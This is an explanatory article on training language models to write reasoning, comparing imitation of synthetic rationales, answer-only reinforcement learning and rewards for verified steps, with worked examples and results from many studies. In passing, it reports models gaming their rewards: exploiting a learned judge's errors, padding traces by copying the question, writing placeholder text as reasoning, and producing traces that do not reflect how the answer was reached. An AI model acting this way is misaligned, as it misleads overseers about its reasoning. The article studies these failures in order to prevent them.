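# Rewarding verified reasoning steps instead of imitating synthetic rationales

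## Three ways to train written reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many models write out their working before answering, such as a few lines of arithmetic, a comparison of chess moves, or pages of trial and error. Developers train them to do this because it tends to raise accuracy on problems that take several steps. The oldest training method is to have the model copy worked solutions. Developers can also let the model write its own working and reward it when the final answer is right, or go further and check each line of the working against what it describes. Researchers disagree about whether this extra checking produces models that handle unfamiliar tasks better.

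A *trace* is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. A *rationale* is a trace used as training data, and a *synthetic rationale* is one written by a model or a program. Synthetic rationales are common because step-by-step solutions by human annotators are expensive to collect, prohibitively so according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). The *underlying object* is the thing a step is about, which determines whether the step is true or false. For a chess comment, it is the position on the board, and for a word problem, it is the set of quantities described.

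Calling a model's intermediate text a "trace" does not mean that it records any thinking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to the phrase "reasoning trace" because it suggests that the text reveals the model's workings, which nobody has shown.

A small problem is enough to show how the training methods differ. There are 3 boxes with 4 pens in each, and someone removes 2 pens. How many are left? The answer is 10. Suppose a model writes four traces, the last number in each being its final answer:

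- A: 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10
- B: 3 × 4 = 14, 14 − 2 = 10
- C: 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 9
- D: 3 × 4 = 14, 14 − 2 = 12

A is correct throughout. B has two mistakes that cancel out. C has a mistake at the end, and D has one at the start, followed by a correct subtraction.

### Imitation

In imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, the data consist of questions, rationales and answers. The training program feeds the model a question and the opening of a rationale, reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the rationale, and adjusts the model's parameters so that this probability rises. It does this at every position. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, write the objective as the log-probability of the rationale and answer together, given the question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages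 over the tokens. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, that average is the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | question, tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives probability 1 to every token of the rationale.

Suppose the model has just read "3 × 4 =" and gives probability 0.6 to "12" and 0.01 to "14". If the data contain trace A, this position adds −ln 0.6, about 0.5, to the sum. If the data contain trace B, it adds −ln 0.01, about 4.6, and the update pushes harder towards "14" than it would have towards "12", because the model gave "14" a lower probability. The formula does not measure whether either answer is correct. Imitating true rationales does make true steps more likely, but this method relies on whoever wrote the rationales to get the steps right.

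Pang and colleagues found a similar result in practice with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it to decide whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact, first by imitating rationales and then with rewards based only on the answer. Randomly corrupting a quarter of the rationales, while keeping their overall pattern, barely affected the result. They conclude that the model learns the procedure rather than the content of particular rationales, though they claim this only for tasks that one fixed procedure solves.

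### Answer-only reward

Training a model on its own rationales, filtered by whether their answers are correct, goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question in a dataset. *STaR* discards attempts with wrong answers, fine-tunes the original model on the rest, and repeats the process with the improved model writing the rationales. For questions the model got wrong, the method reveals the correct answer, asks for a rationale leading to it, and trains on that rationale with the hint removed. With GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, *STaR* reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% when GPT-J was trained to give answers directly.

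The filter does not check the rationale, so it keeps both A and B from the pens group. Zelikman and colleagues give real examples of flawed rationales that lead to correct answers. In one, the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run to its home. The model correctly answered "a tree", but its rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs. They left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem, which is worst where guessing often succeeds.

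Answer-only reward applies this idea to reinforcement learning. A rule extracts the final answer from the model's response and awards 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from rewards for correct answers and correct output format. These rewards did not directly depend on the content of its traces.

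Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a common way to update a model from rewards. It samples a group of responses to one question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs) and scores each one. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the group average. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well a response should score. GRPO uses the group average instead. It also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Because an advantage only compares a response with others in its group, people often run GRPO with many more samples per question than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from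 Human Feedback* (2025).

The pens traces earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so A and B have an advantage of +0.5, and C and D have −0.5. All tokens in a trace share one advantage, so training makes B's wrong step "3 × 4 = 14" more likely and C's correct step "3 × 4 = 12" less likely. *VeriGate* (2026) names this as one of two weaknesses of GRPO with answer rewards. The other appears when every response in a group earns the same reward. All advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This would happen with four copies of B, or with two of A and two of B.

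*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The pens figures here omit this division, which would change the advantages to +1 and −1 because that group's standard deviation is 0.5. The division enlarges advantages more in lopsided groups. It roughly triples them when seven answers are right and one is wrong, because the standard deviation is then about 0.33, but only doubles them when the answers are evenly split. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias related to question difficulty, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends dropping the division. The choice may not matter much at small scale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants on a 1-billion-parameter model over 80 training steps. The version without the division, which also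 changed how the loss treats length, reached final accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard version.

### Verified step reward

Verified step reward keeps the answer reward and adds a score for the steps. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, write the total as

R = format reward + answer reward + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

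Each r is a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of claim in the trace, the weights w add up to 1, and λ sets how much the steps count relative to the answer. Kim and colleagues can keep the weights fixed or adjust them during training to give more weight to the kinds of claim that the model currently gets most wrong.

A *checker*, meaning a program that decides by rule, search or computation, has to find claims before it can score them, which is hard in free prose. Kim and colleagues therefore start by training the model to imitate synthetic rationales in a rigid format, so that a simple text pattern can find each claim. Once the model has learned the format, the reward trains it to make true claims.

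We can score the pens problem without the format reward, with λ set to 1 and the step score equal to the fraction of equations that are true. A has two true equations out of two, B has none, and C and D have one each. The totals are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1, and the advantages are +1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. B now gets no reinforcement, whereas answer-only reward reinforced it as strongly as A.

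B's advantage in this group is (1 − λ)/2, so it is exactly zero only because λ is 1. If λ is below 1, training still reinforces B, though less than before. If λ is above 1, training discourages B even though its answer is correct. The advantages of C and D stay at −0.5 for any λ.

*DeepSeekMath* shows that imitation, answer-filtered tuning and GRPO all follow the same kind of gradient. Each changes the log-probability of the tokens in some text, and the methods differ in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies the change. For the four pens traces, ignoring GRPO's penalty for drift, the multipliers are:

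| Trace | Imitation, if the trace is in the data | Answer filter, as in STaR | Answer-only GRPO | GRPO with verified steps (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding the step scores into one total still gives the whole trace a single advantage, so C's correct first line is penalized along with its wrong second line. *DeepSeekMath* describes a finer version that compares each step's score with the average over all steps in the group, and gives each token the sum of these differences from its own step onward. For the pens equations alone, without the answer reward, the average step score is 0.5. A's first line gets +1 and B's gets −1, as they should. But this finer credit does not always single out the faulty step. C's true first line gets 0 because the error after it cancels the credit,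 and D's false first line also gets 0 because a true equation follows it.

In *DeepSeekMath*, a learned judge scored the steps. This is a model that estimates whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sharply distinguishes such judges from checkers, because a judge must be trained on labelled steps and the model it scores can learn to exploit its mistakes. Judges are usually used for mathematics in ordinary prose, where no exact checker exists.

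### What a true step has to be true of

Half of trace D passes the equation check because 14 − 2 = 12 is correct arithmetic. But the problem contains no collection of 14 pens, so the line agrees only with the rest of the trace. It is not a *grounded claim*, which is a claim that agrees with the underlying object. A stricter checker could count an equation only if it is true and every number it starts from is a quantity in the problem. D's step score would then fall from 0.5 to 0, and its advantage from −0.5 to about −0.9. B's advantage would rise slightly above zero because the group average would drop.

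Even this is not strict enough. A trace that runs 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 3 = 9 contains only true equations and only numbers from the problem, but it wrongly subtracts the number of boxes. To catch that error, a checker must compare the quantities each step uses with the ones it should use. Puduppully and colleagues had such a checker for iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated school math problems whose generator records every dependency between quantities. Their program verifies that a trace defines every name before using it, takes exactly the prescribed inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on only flawless rationales. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with a trace that failed the check. More than half of those traces passed every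 test of syntax and arithmetic but failed because a step used the wrong quantity.

This checker also has a gap because it ignores which operation combines the inputs. In the pens example, it would accept 3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5. A *valid trace* is therefore one that passes the particular checks used in an experiment, and "validity" may mean quite different things in two experiments.

### Four properties of a trace

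Validity depends on how a trace relates to the problem. Discussions of reasoning often conflate three other properties, which depend on how the trace relates to the model.

Researchers can test whether traces help a model answer by comparing its accuracy with and without them over many questions. A trace can help even if its reasoning is invalid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that traces can improve performance without meaning what they appear to mean.

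The answer may also depend on the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this dependence, or *causal importance*, by cutting a trace off after each token and forcing the model to answer early. They average the differences between the probability of the model's answer at each cut and its probability after the full trace. A result near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything. One could also edit trace A so that it begins 3 × 4 = 14 and see whether the model now answers 12. If it still answers 10, the answer did not depend on that line. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace contains enough to determine the answer from whether the model uses it, since the model may work from the question alone. Yu and colleagues note the reverse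 case, in which a model relies on a trace too vague for anyone else to check. Relying on a trace can also hurt, as when a model multiplies wrongly and follows its mistake to the wrong answer, 12.

Finally, a trace may report the computation that the model carried out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this property faithfulness and treats it as a separate target of evaluation from validity. Trace D could faithfully record a multiplication that the model got wrong, and Trace A could be unfaithful if the model reached its answer by recognising a familiar problem instead of working through the steps. Faithfulness is the hardest of the four properties to test because it requires evidence from inside the network. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for such evidence in nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that a model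 often commits to an answer at a different point from where the answer appears in the text. The most common mismatch was a model continuing to write after it had already committed.

Verified step reward acts directly on validity alone. A model could learn to write impeccable equations and still take its answer from elsewhere.

### The argument for checking steps

The case for replacing imitated rationales with checked reasoning has four premises:

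1. Imitation rewards resemblance to a rationale, whether or not the rationale is true.
2. Answer-only reward leaves the steps unconstrained.
3. When a checker scores the steps, the steps become more accurate.
4. Models whose steps are more accurate transfer better, meaning that they improve more on tasks that differ from the training tasks in kind or difficulty.

Each premise needs its own evidence. The first two follow from the formulas, but only in the narrow sense that neither objective contains a term for whether a step is true. Answer-only reward still favours true steps indirectly when false ones rarely lead to the right answer, and how rarely they do depends on the task. Zelikman and colleagues observed that in multi-digit addition, an error in one line was extremely likely to make the final sum wrong. In a five-way multiple-choice question, by contrast, a blind guess is right one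 time in five.

For the third premise, Kim and colleagues ran a test very close to the pens example. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and measured the fraction of equations in its traces that were true. After the opening round of imitation, the fraction was 0.638. Adding answer-only GRPO raised it to 0.658, and adding verified step reward raised it to 0.905. A second measure, how often the final answer matched the trace's own conclusion, fell from 0.821 to 0.621 under answer-only reward and rose to 0.889 with step checks. These results are good evidence that the steps improve on what the checker measures, but weaker evidence of grounding, because the equation measure would give D credit for 14 − 2 = 12.

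The same experiment does not support the fourth premise. Final-answer accuracy was 0.763 with step checks and 0.760 without them, on test problems of the same kind as the training problems. Zelikman and colleagues did find some support for the premise. When they sampled rationales more randomly, more correct answers came with bad reasoning, and the models they trained on those rationales were consistently worse. By contrast, Puduppully and colleagues found that training on lightly scrambled rationales barely reduced accuracy, even on problems harder than those in training.

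## Rewarding only the answer: algorithmic tasks and fictional-world questions

Checking steps takes more work than checking answers, so the case for checking them depends on how well models reason when only their answers are rewarded. The results of two 2026 experiments seem to conflict. In one, small models trained with answer-only reward often wrote traces that had little bearing on their answers. In the other, the same kind of reward led models to write more of the right intermediate results, and they improved on questions quite unlike their training data.

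### Forty algorithmic tasks

Yu and colleagues used ReasoningGym, an open-source library of programs that generate puzzles and grade the answers. They chose 40 tasks, such as rotating a matrix, counting bits and solving a small sudoku. They favoured tasks that the starting model sometimes solved, and ran GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

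Their formula for causal importance, which the previous section described in words, is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer when the trace is cut after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. If the model is certain of its answer after the whole trace, a cut where that answer had probability 0.2 adds 0.42 to the sum, and one where it had probability 0.9 adds 0.04.

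The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, assesses what another reader could get from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. They instruct this model to follow the trace exactly and add no knowledge of its own.

SR = 1 if reply(question, trace) = reply(trace alone), otherwise 0

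If a trace is vague, the second model has to rely on the question, so the two replies differ. The measure is lenient because a trace can skip steps and still score 1.

Neither measure checks whether a step is true. For example, trace D from the pens problem reads 3 × 4 = 14, 14 − 2 = 12. With the final 12 deleted, a second model that follows instructions would reply 12 both times, so SR is 1. If the first model got its answer from those lines, CIR is also high.

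During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. On each measure, more than half the tasks did not decline, so answer-only reward is unreliable here but does not always spoil the trace. Some declines were extreme. After training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the study's Llama model wrote "reasoning process here" as its trace, the placeholder text from its instructions.

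Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with a prompt that made the model answer at once, with no trace, and the results suggest why this happens. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than the models that did not. On the remaining tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So on the tasks with low CIR and SR, the model seems to have learned to get the answer without relying on the trace.

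Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Competition mathematics came close to that. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard collection of such problems, accuracy went from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, all with answer-only reward. Model size and family matter too. Most tasks ended with low values on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas on the 7-billion version more of them ended with a higher SR. (Answer-only reward also degraded written analysis in chess, which has its own section below.)

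Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a small amount of imitation before the reinforcement learning. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, then trained the small model to imitate 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces without the final answers. With no imitation, CIR ended around 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy around 0.3. After 64 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy in the runs with more traces ended between roughly 0.5 and 0.63. Imitating synthetic rationales therefore helped here as preparation for reinforcement learning.

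The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only reward. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. Kim and colleagues' step checks had also improved the traces but not the answers.

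### Invented people and generated word problems

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether training on made-up material helps models answer real multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages. They trained four open models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with GRPO, using 10,000 questions from a single generator in each run.

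One generator, PhantomWiki, invents 25 people and writes an article about each. The model sees all 25 articles and a question such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the birdwatcher?" Each question takes one to nine hops to answer. Another generator, GSM-∞, produces school word problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. The other two, both from ReasoningGym, produce questions about family trees and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The reward depended only on the answer, with partial credit on PhantomWiki because some of its questions have several correct answers.

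All four models improved on five benchmarks of multi-hop questions, most of them drawn from Wikipedia. After training on PhantomWiki, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 score by between 56% and 131% in relative terms. F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. Facts about invented people don't help on these benchmarks, so the model must have learned something about handling questions. Transfer was less consistent in Qwen models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. These models started out stronger, and the researchers trained them with fewer samples per question because memory was limited.

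Some of the improvement could come from better formatting. To test this, Kabra and colleagues trained models with a reward only for putting the answer inside the required markers. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA, a benchmark of two-hop questions, from 0.02 to 0.43, so much of that model's apparent gain in reasoning came from formatting. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

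For the two benchmarks that come with correct answers to the sub-questions, the researchers also counted how often each answer appeared in the trace. The share rose during training, even though the reward did not depend on the trace. This method only matches strings, so it counts a name even when the sentence containing it is false. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a check of the claims would be.

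The comparison with imitation used GSM-∞, whose generator builds a graph of the calculation for each problem and so can supply a correct solution. Kabra and colleagues trained two models to imitate these solutions and two to earn reward for answers:

| Model | Test | Before training | Imitation | Answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-∞ (accuracy) | 0.024 | 0.774 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
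| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-∞ (accuracy) | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.594 | 0.576 | 0.666 |

On the smaller model, imitation scored higher than reward on the training task but lower on HotpotQA. Kabra and colleagues conclude that imitation brought no transfer, which is slightly too strong. The smaller model gained 0.04 on HotpotQA from imitation, about a third of its gain from reward, though this could be noise because each score has a standard error of about 0.02. Reasoning accounts for under 0.03 of the larger model's HotpotQA gain from reward, since training on format alone had already brought it to 0.64. The clearest evidence that reward training transfers is therefore the smaller model's rise to 0.479, well above the 0.38 it reached from format training.

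This result counts against the argument that imitation fails because synthetic rationales contain false steps. The GSM-∞ rationales were correct by construction, yet imitating them still transferred less well than training with no step checks. Kabra and colleagues did not try rewarding steps, so checks might still have helped, but transfer did not require them.

The comparison covers two small models, one source of rationales and one target benchmark. Another possible explanation for the result has little to do with truth. Qwen3 models are already extensively trained to work through problems at length, and copying thousands of templated solutions may have displaced that habit, while reward let each model keep its own way of working. The experiment did not test this explanation. The section on transfer discusses general accounts of why reward and imitation generalise differently.

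### When a model has to write the steps down

The two experiments are compatible if answer-only reward improves a trace mainly when the model needs the trace to reach the answer. Neither group tested this interpretation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If that is enough to solve a puzzle, the model can learn to solve it without using the text, and the reward then doesn't favour good steps over filler. It is much less likely to be enough for a question that draws on nine articles.

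Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task of the demanding kind. The model gets a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, plus a starting point, and must find the end of the chain containing that point. They prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a fixed number of layers can always answer in one step. The task is easy if the model writes out the chain link by link.

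They then analysed a simplified one-layer transformer trained only on whether its final answer was right. Many inefficient strategies also earn full reward, such as moving back and forth along the chain until reaching the end. Even without a step checker, training drives the model towards writing the correct next point at every step, provided that enough training examples start near the end of their chain. Without any such examples, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

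Their experiment with a full-sized language model is more directly comparable because it used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as Yu and colleagues. The model had to find the value of one variable in a system of equations whose variables depend on one another. After training on only the hardest level, level 15, it got 52.9% of level-15 problems right. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and even a mixture of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained on a version where the relevant variables form a single chain, and had a language model classify 100 of the correct solutions. In 98 of them, the trained model traced the chain backwards and then computed the values forwards. Since the starting model was the same, the contrast with the futile traces on ReasoningGym probably comes from the tasks and the mix of difficulties. Kabra's training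 sets also ranged from very easy questions to hard ones.

This interpretation does not explain every result. On the eight tasks where Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate traces from o3-mini, accuracy rose well above what answer-only reward had achieved alone. Written steps would have helped on those tasks, but the model did not learn to write them through reinforcement learning. The model's starting habits also seem to matter, since the reward can reinforce a useful step only if the model writes one. Across the 40 tasks, CIR and SR before training correlated with their values afterward (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62).

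The two groups also measured different things. Kabra and colleagues did not run a truncation test, so it is unknown whether the models relied on the intermediate answers they wrote.

### Rewarding paths through a knowledge graph

Multi-hop questions are a natural place to try rewarding the steps as well as the answer, because the facts that link question to answer can come from a database. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (metoclopramide, treats, gastroparesis). A program can join several triples end to end into a path and generate a question from it, so the intermediate facts are known in advance.

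Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this with a large medical graph. A language model wrote 24,660 multiple-choice training questions from paths of one to three hops. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to imitate synthetic rationales for most of these and then ran GRPO on the remaining 5,000. The answer reward was 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. To this they added a path reward:

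path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two path entities appear, up to a maximum of 1.5

Coverage is the fraction of words in the path's entity names that also appear in the trace. Another factor lowers the reward for repetitive text.

This falls short of verified step reward because the formula doesn't score the relations between entities. A trace in which metoclopramide *causes* gastroparesis scores as highly as one in which it treats the condition. A wrong answer whose trace includes every entity also gets a higher reward (−1 + 1.5 = 0.5) than a right answer whose trace includes none (0.1).

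Even so, the trained models did well. On a separate test of 3,675 questions with two to five hops, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 83.6%, compared with 76.0% for imitation alone on the full training set. The advantage was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, both longer than any in training. Kansal and Jha credit the path reward for this. But that comparison changes two things at once, since the imitation-only model had no reinforcement learning of any kind. The relevant control is in their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model:

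| Reward used after imitation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only, no penalty for errors | 79.46% |
| Answer only, with penalty | 79.54% |
| Path and answer, no penalty | 68.03% |
| Path and answer, with penalty | 82.20% |

The best version gained 11.3 points, 8.7 from answer-only reward and 2.7 from adding the path reward. Without the penalty for errors, adding the path reward made the model worse than imitation alone. When Kansal and Jha skipped the imitation stage, answer-only reward beat the path reward at all three training set sizes they tried. They report only overall accuracy for these variants, so we don't know whether the extra 2.7 points come from the longer questions, where they would count as transfer.

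Part of the gain may also come from how GRPO works. Kansal and Jha sampled only two responses per question. At this level of accuracy, both responses in most pairs get the same answer-only reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A path score breaks many of those ties, so the model learns from more of its data. Almost any graded score that correlates with good answers might do the same.

A later paper, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), uses a similar coverage score but sets it to zero when the answer is wrong, which removes the incentive to name entities without answering correctly. A model can hardly combine facts it has not learned, and rewarding it for combining facts will not teach it the missing ones. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions from graphs about gastroparesis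 and diabetes, searched for single facts that it still got wrong, and trained it further on those before reinforcement learning. The repaired models then improved more, and more steadily, on questions of three to five hops.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real check of reasoning steps against a graph. In *Lung-R1*, they built a graph of lung disease with 164,308 relations and used it to score two features of each trace. The first was the share of medical claims that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support. The second was the share of stated relations that have a valid type and run in the right direction, so confusing a treatment with a cause would lower the reward. A third component scored the diagnosis.

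This reward hardly changed the diagnoses of a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate 15,147 synthetic rationales. On 300 patient records, the average score went from 4.3575 to 4.3583 out of 5. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 67.2% to 67.6%, a gain of one question in 250. Written answers to questions about lung disease improved more, from 4.298 to 4.416 out of 5, but Zeng and colleagues did not test the diagnosis reward alone, so the gain may not come from the graph. Part of the problem may be that the graph holds general facts about lung disease. It can confirm that pneumonia causes fever, but not that the patient in the record has a fever.

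## Molecules: checking chemical claims against the structure

Chemistry questions usually concern a particular molecule, given in the question or the answer, so a program can check claims against the molecule's structure. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, used such a program to measure false claims in traces, then to train a model to make fewer of them. The training worked, with no measurable loss of accuracy, but the experiments suggest that the model's answers hardly depended on the claims it had learned to get right.

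### How a program checks a claim about a molecule

A molecule can be drawn as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. Language models usually receive this graph as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is written CC(=O)O. Each letter is an atom, "=" marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a branch. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms because software can place them using the number of bonds each atom normally forms.

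A carboxylic acid is a carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to a second oxygen, which carries a hydrogen. It is one of many *functional groups*, small arrangements of atoms that give molecules a characteristic behaviour. A program such as RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, can check the statement "this molecule contains a carboxylic acid" by searching the molecule's graph for atoms and bonds that fit the description, which gives a yes-or-no answer.

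The search has to run on the graph, not the text. Ethyl acetate is written CC(=O)OCC, which begins with the entire string for acetic acid, CC(=O)O. But its second oxygen is bonded to a carbon where the acid has a hydrogen, so it is an ester, and the graph search correctly finds no acid.

Language models have only a molecule's text representation to work from, and small models interpret it poorly. *Back to Basics* (Wang, Feng and Wei, 2026) tested several models on counting the atoms other than hydrogen in a molecule. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was right 6% of the time, and it never converted a SMILES string into the correct chemical formula. Models like this are unlikely to describe functional groups reliably.

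Exact checking covers only statements about structure. A graph search can't determine whether a group makes a molecule more toxic or why one reaction is favored over another.

### Functional groups that appear nowhere

Li and colleagues' checker finds chemical terms in a trace with a hand-built list of names and synonyms, looks up the structural pattern for each term, and runs the graph search, all without a language model. One of the researchers reviewed 257 extracted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and judged 249 of the extractions correct. The researchers did not measure how many claims the checker misses, and it does not detect any wording outside its list.

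What a claim should match depends on the task. When the model describes a given molecule, the claim must match that molecule. When the model produces a molecule from a description, a claim may refer to the description, to the molecule the model is about to propose, or to the correct one. Li and colleagues therefore count a claim as an *extrinsic reasoning fabrication* only if the group it mentions is missing from the input, from the model's predicted molecule and, where the task has one, from the reference answer. In one of their examples, the trace mentions nitrogen atoms, but the model then gives the correct molecule, which contains none.

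This definition is lenient. If a model proposes the wrong molecule but describes it accurately, its claims pass, much as 14 − 2 = 12 passed the equation check in trace D of the pens problem. A trace without fabrications can still contain ungrounded claims.

Li and colleagues tested four open reasoning models. Chem-R (8 billion parameters), ChemDFM-R (14 billion) and ether-0 (24 billion) are chemistry models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a general one. They asked 16,107 questions across twelve tasks. One task was to write a molecule from a description, another was to describe a given molecule, and a third was retrosynthesis, or working out what starting materials would produce a given molecule. The other nine involved generating, editing or optimising molecules as instructed. The model that fabricated least still invented about one in seven of the groups it named.

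Fabrication was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. On the 3,300 descriptions, Chem-R produced exactly the right molecule 41% of the time, and 35% of its traces contained at least one fabrication. If the two were independent, about 14% of responses would have both a right answer and a fabrication, and 13% did. The correlation between the fabrication score and correctness was smaller than 0.02 on this task, −0.04 for describing molecules and −0.05 for retrosynthesis.

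Answer-only reward can therefore do little to discourage fabrication here, because traces with invented groups earn it about as often as clean ones.

### One model at four stages of training

The history of Chem-R makes it possible to compare training methods on one model. Li and colleagues ran the same questions through four versions of it and measured what share of the functional groups named in the traces were fabricated:

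| Version | Fabricated share |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After imitation of chemical rationales | 22.1% |
| After answer-only GRPO (the released Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After GRPO with checked claims (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

Imitation removed more than a third of the fabrications, which is evidence against the view that copying rationales teaches only style. The rationales were unusually careful. According to *Chem-R* (2025), a teacher model first wrote a general protocol for reasoning about chemistry, with warnings drawn from failed attempts, and then wrote rationales that followed it. But Chem-R had also trained on plain question-and-answer pairs before training on any rationales, so some of the improvement may come from added chemistry knowledge. Answer-only reward then left the fabrication rate where it was, as expected from the near-zero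 correlations.

For the last stage, Li and colleagues continued training from the released Chem-R with this reward:

r = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer × clean + 0.4 × (1 − H/100) + 0.2 × grounded

Here "clean" is 1 if the checker finds no fabrication and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns its 0.4 only if the trace is clean. H is a penalty from 0 to 100 that combines fabrications with three other faults: contradictions within the trace, invalid answers, and answers that depart from the reference or the task's requirements. The last term rewards naming groups that the checker confirms:

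grounded = 2 × min(v, 5)/5 × v/(v + f)

v is the number of different groups confirmed and f the number fabricated. This term gives the model a reason to keep making claims, since otherwise it could avoid errors by naming very little.

Suppose a model correctly writes a molecule from a description and names four groups in its trace. If all four are real, the reward is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 1.22. If one is invented, the answer term disappears, the other terms shrink a little, and the reward falls to about 0.66. A trace that names four real groups but ends in the wrong molecule would get roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how far that molecule is from the correct one. So this reward can rank a wrong answer with a clean trace above a right answer with one invented group. Kansal and Jha's path reward had a similar quirk.

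Despite this, Li and colleagues report no measurable loss on any task metric, and Chem-R-Faithful had the highest average performance of the five models they compared. Between 84% and 91% of its traces were clean, depending on the task family. The traces were about as long as before, so the model had not stopped reasoning in words.

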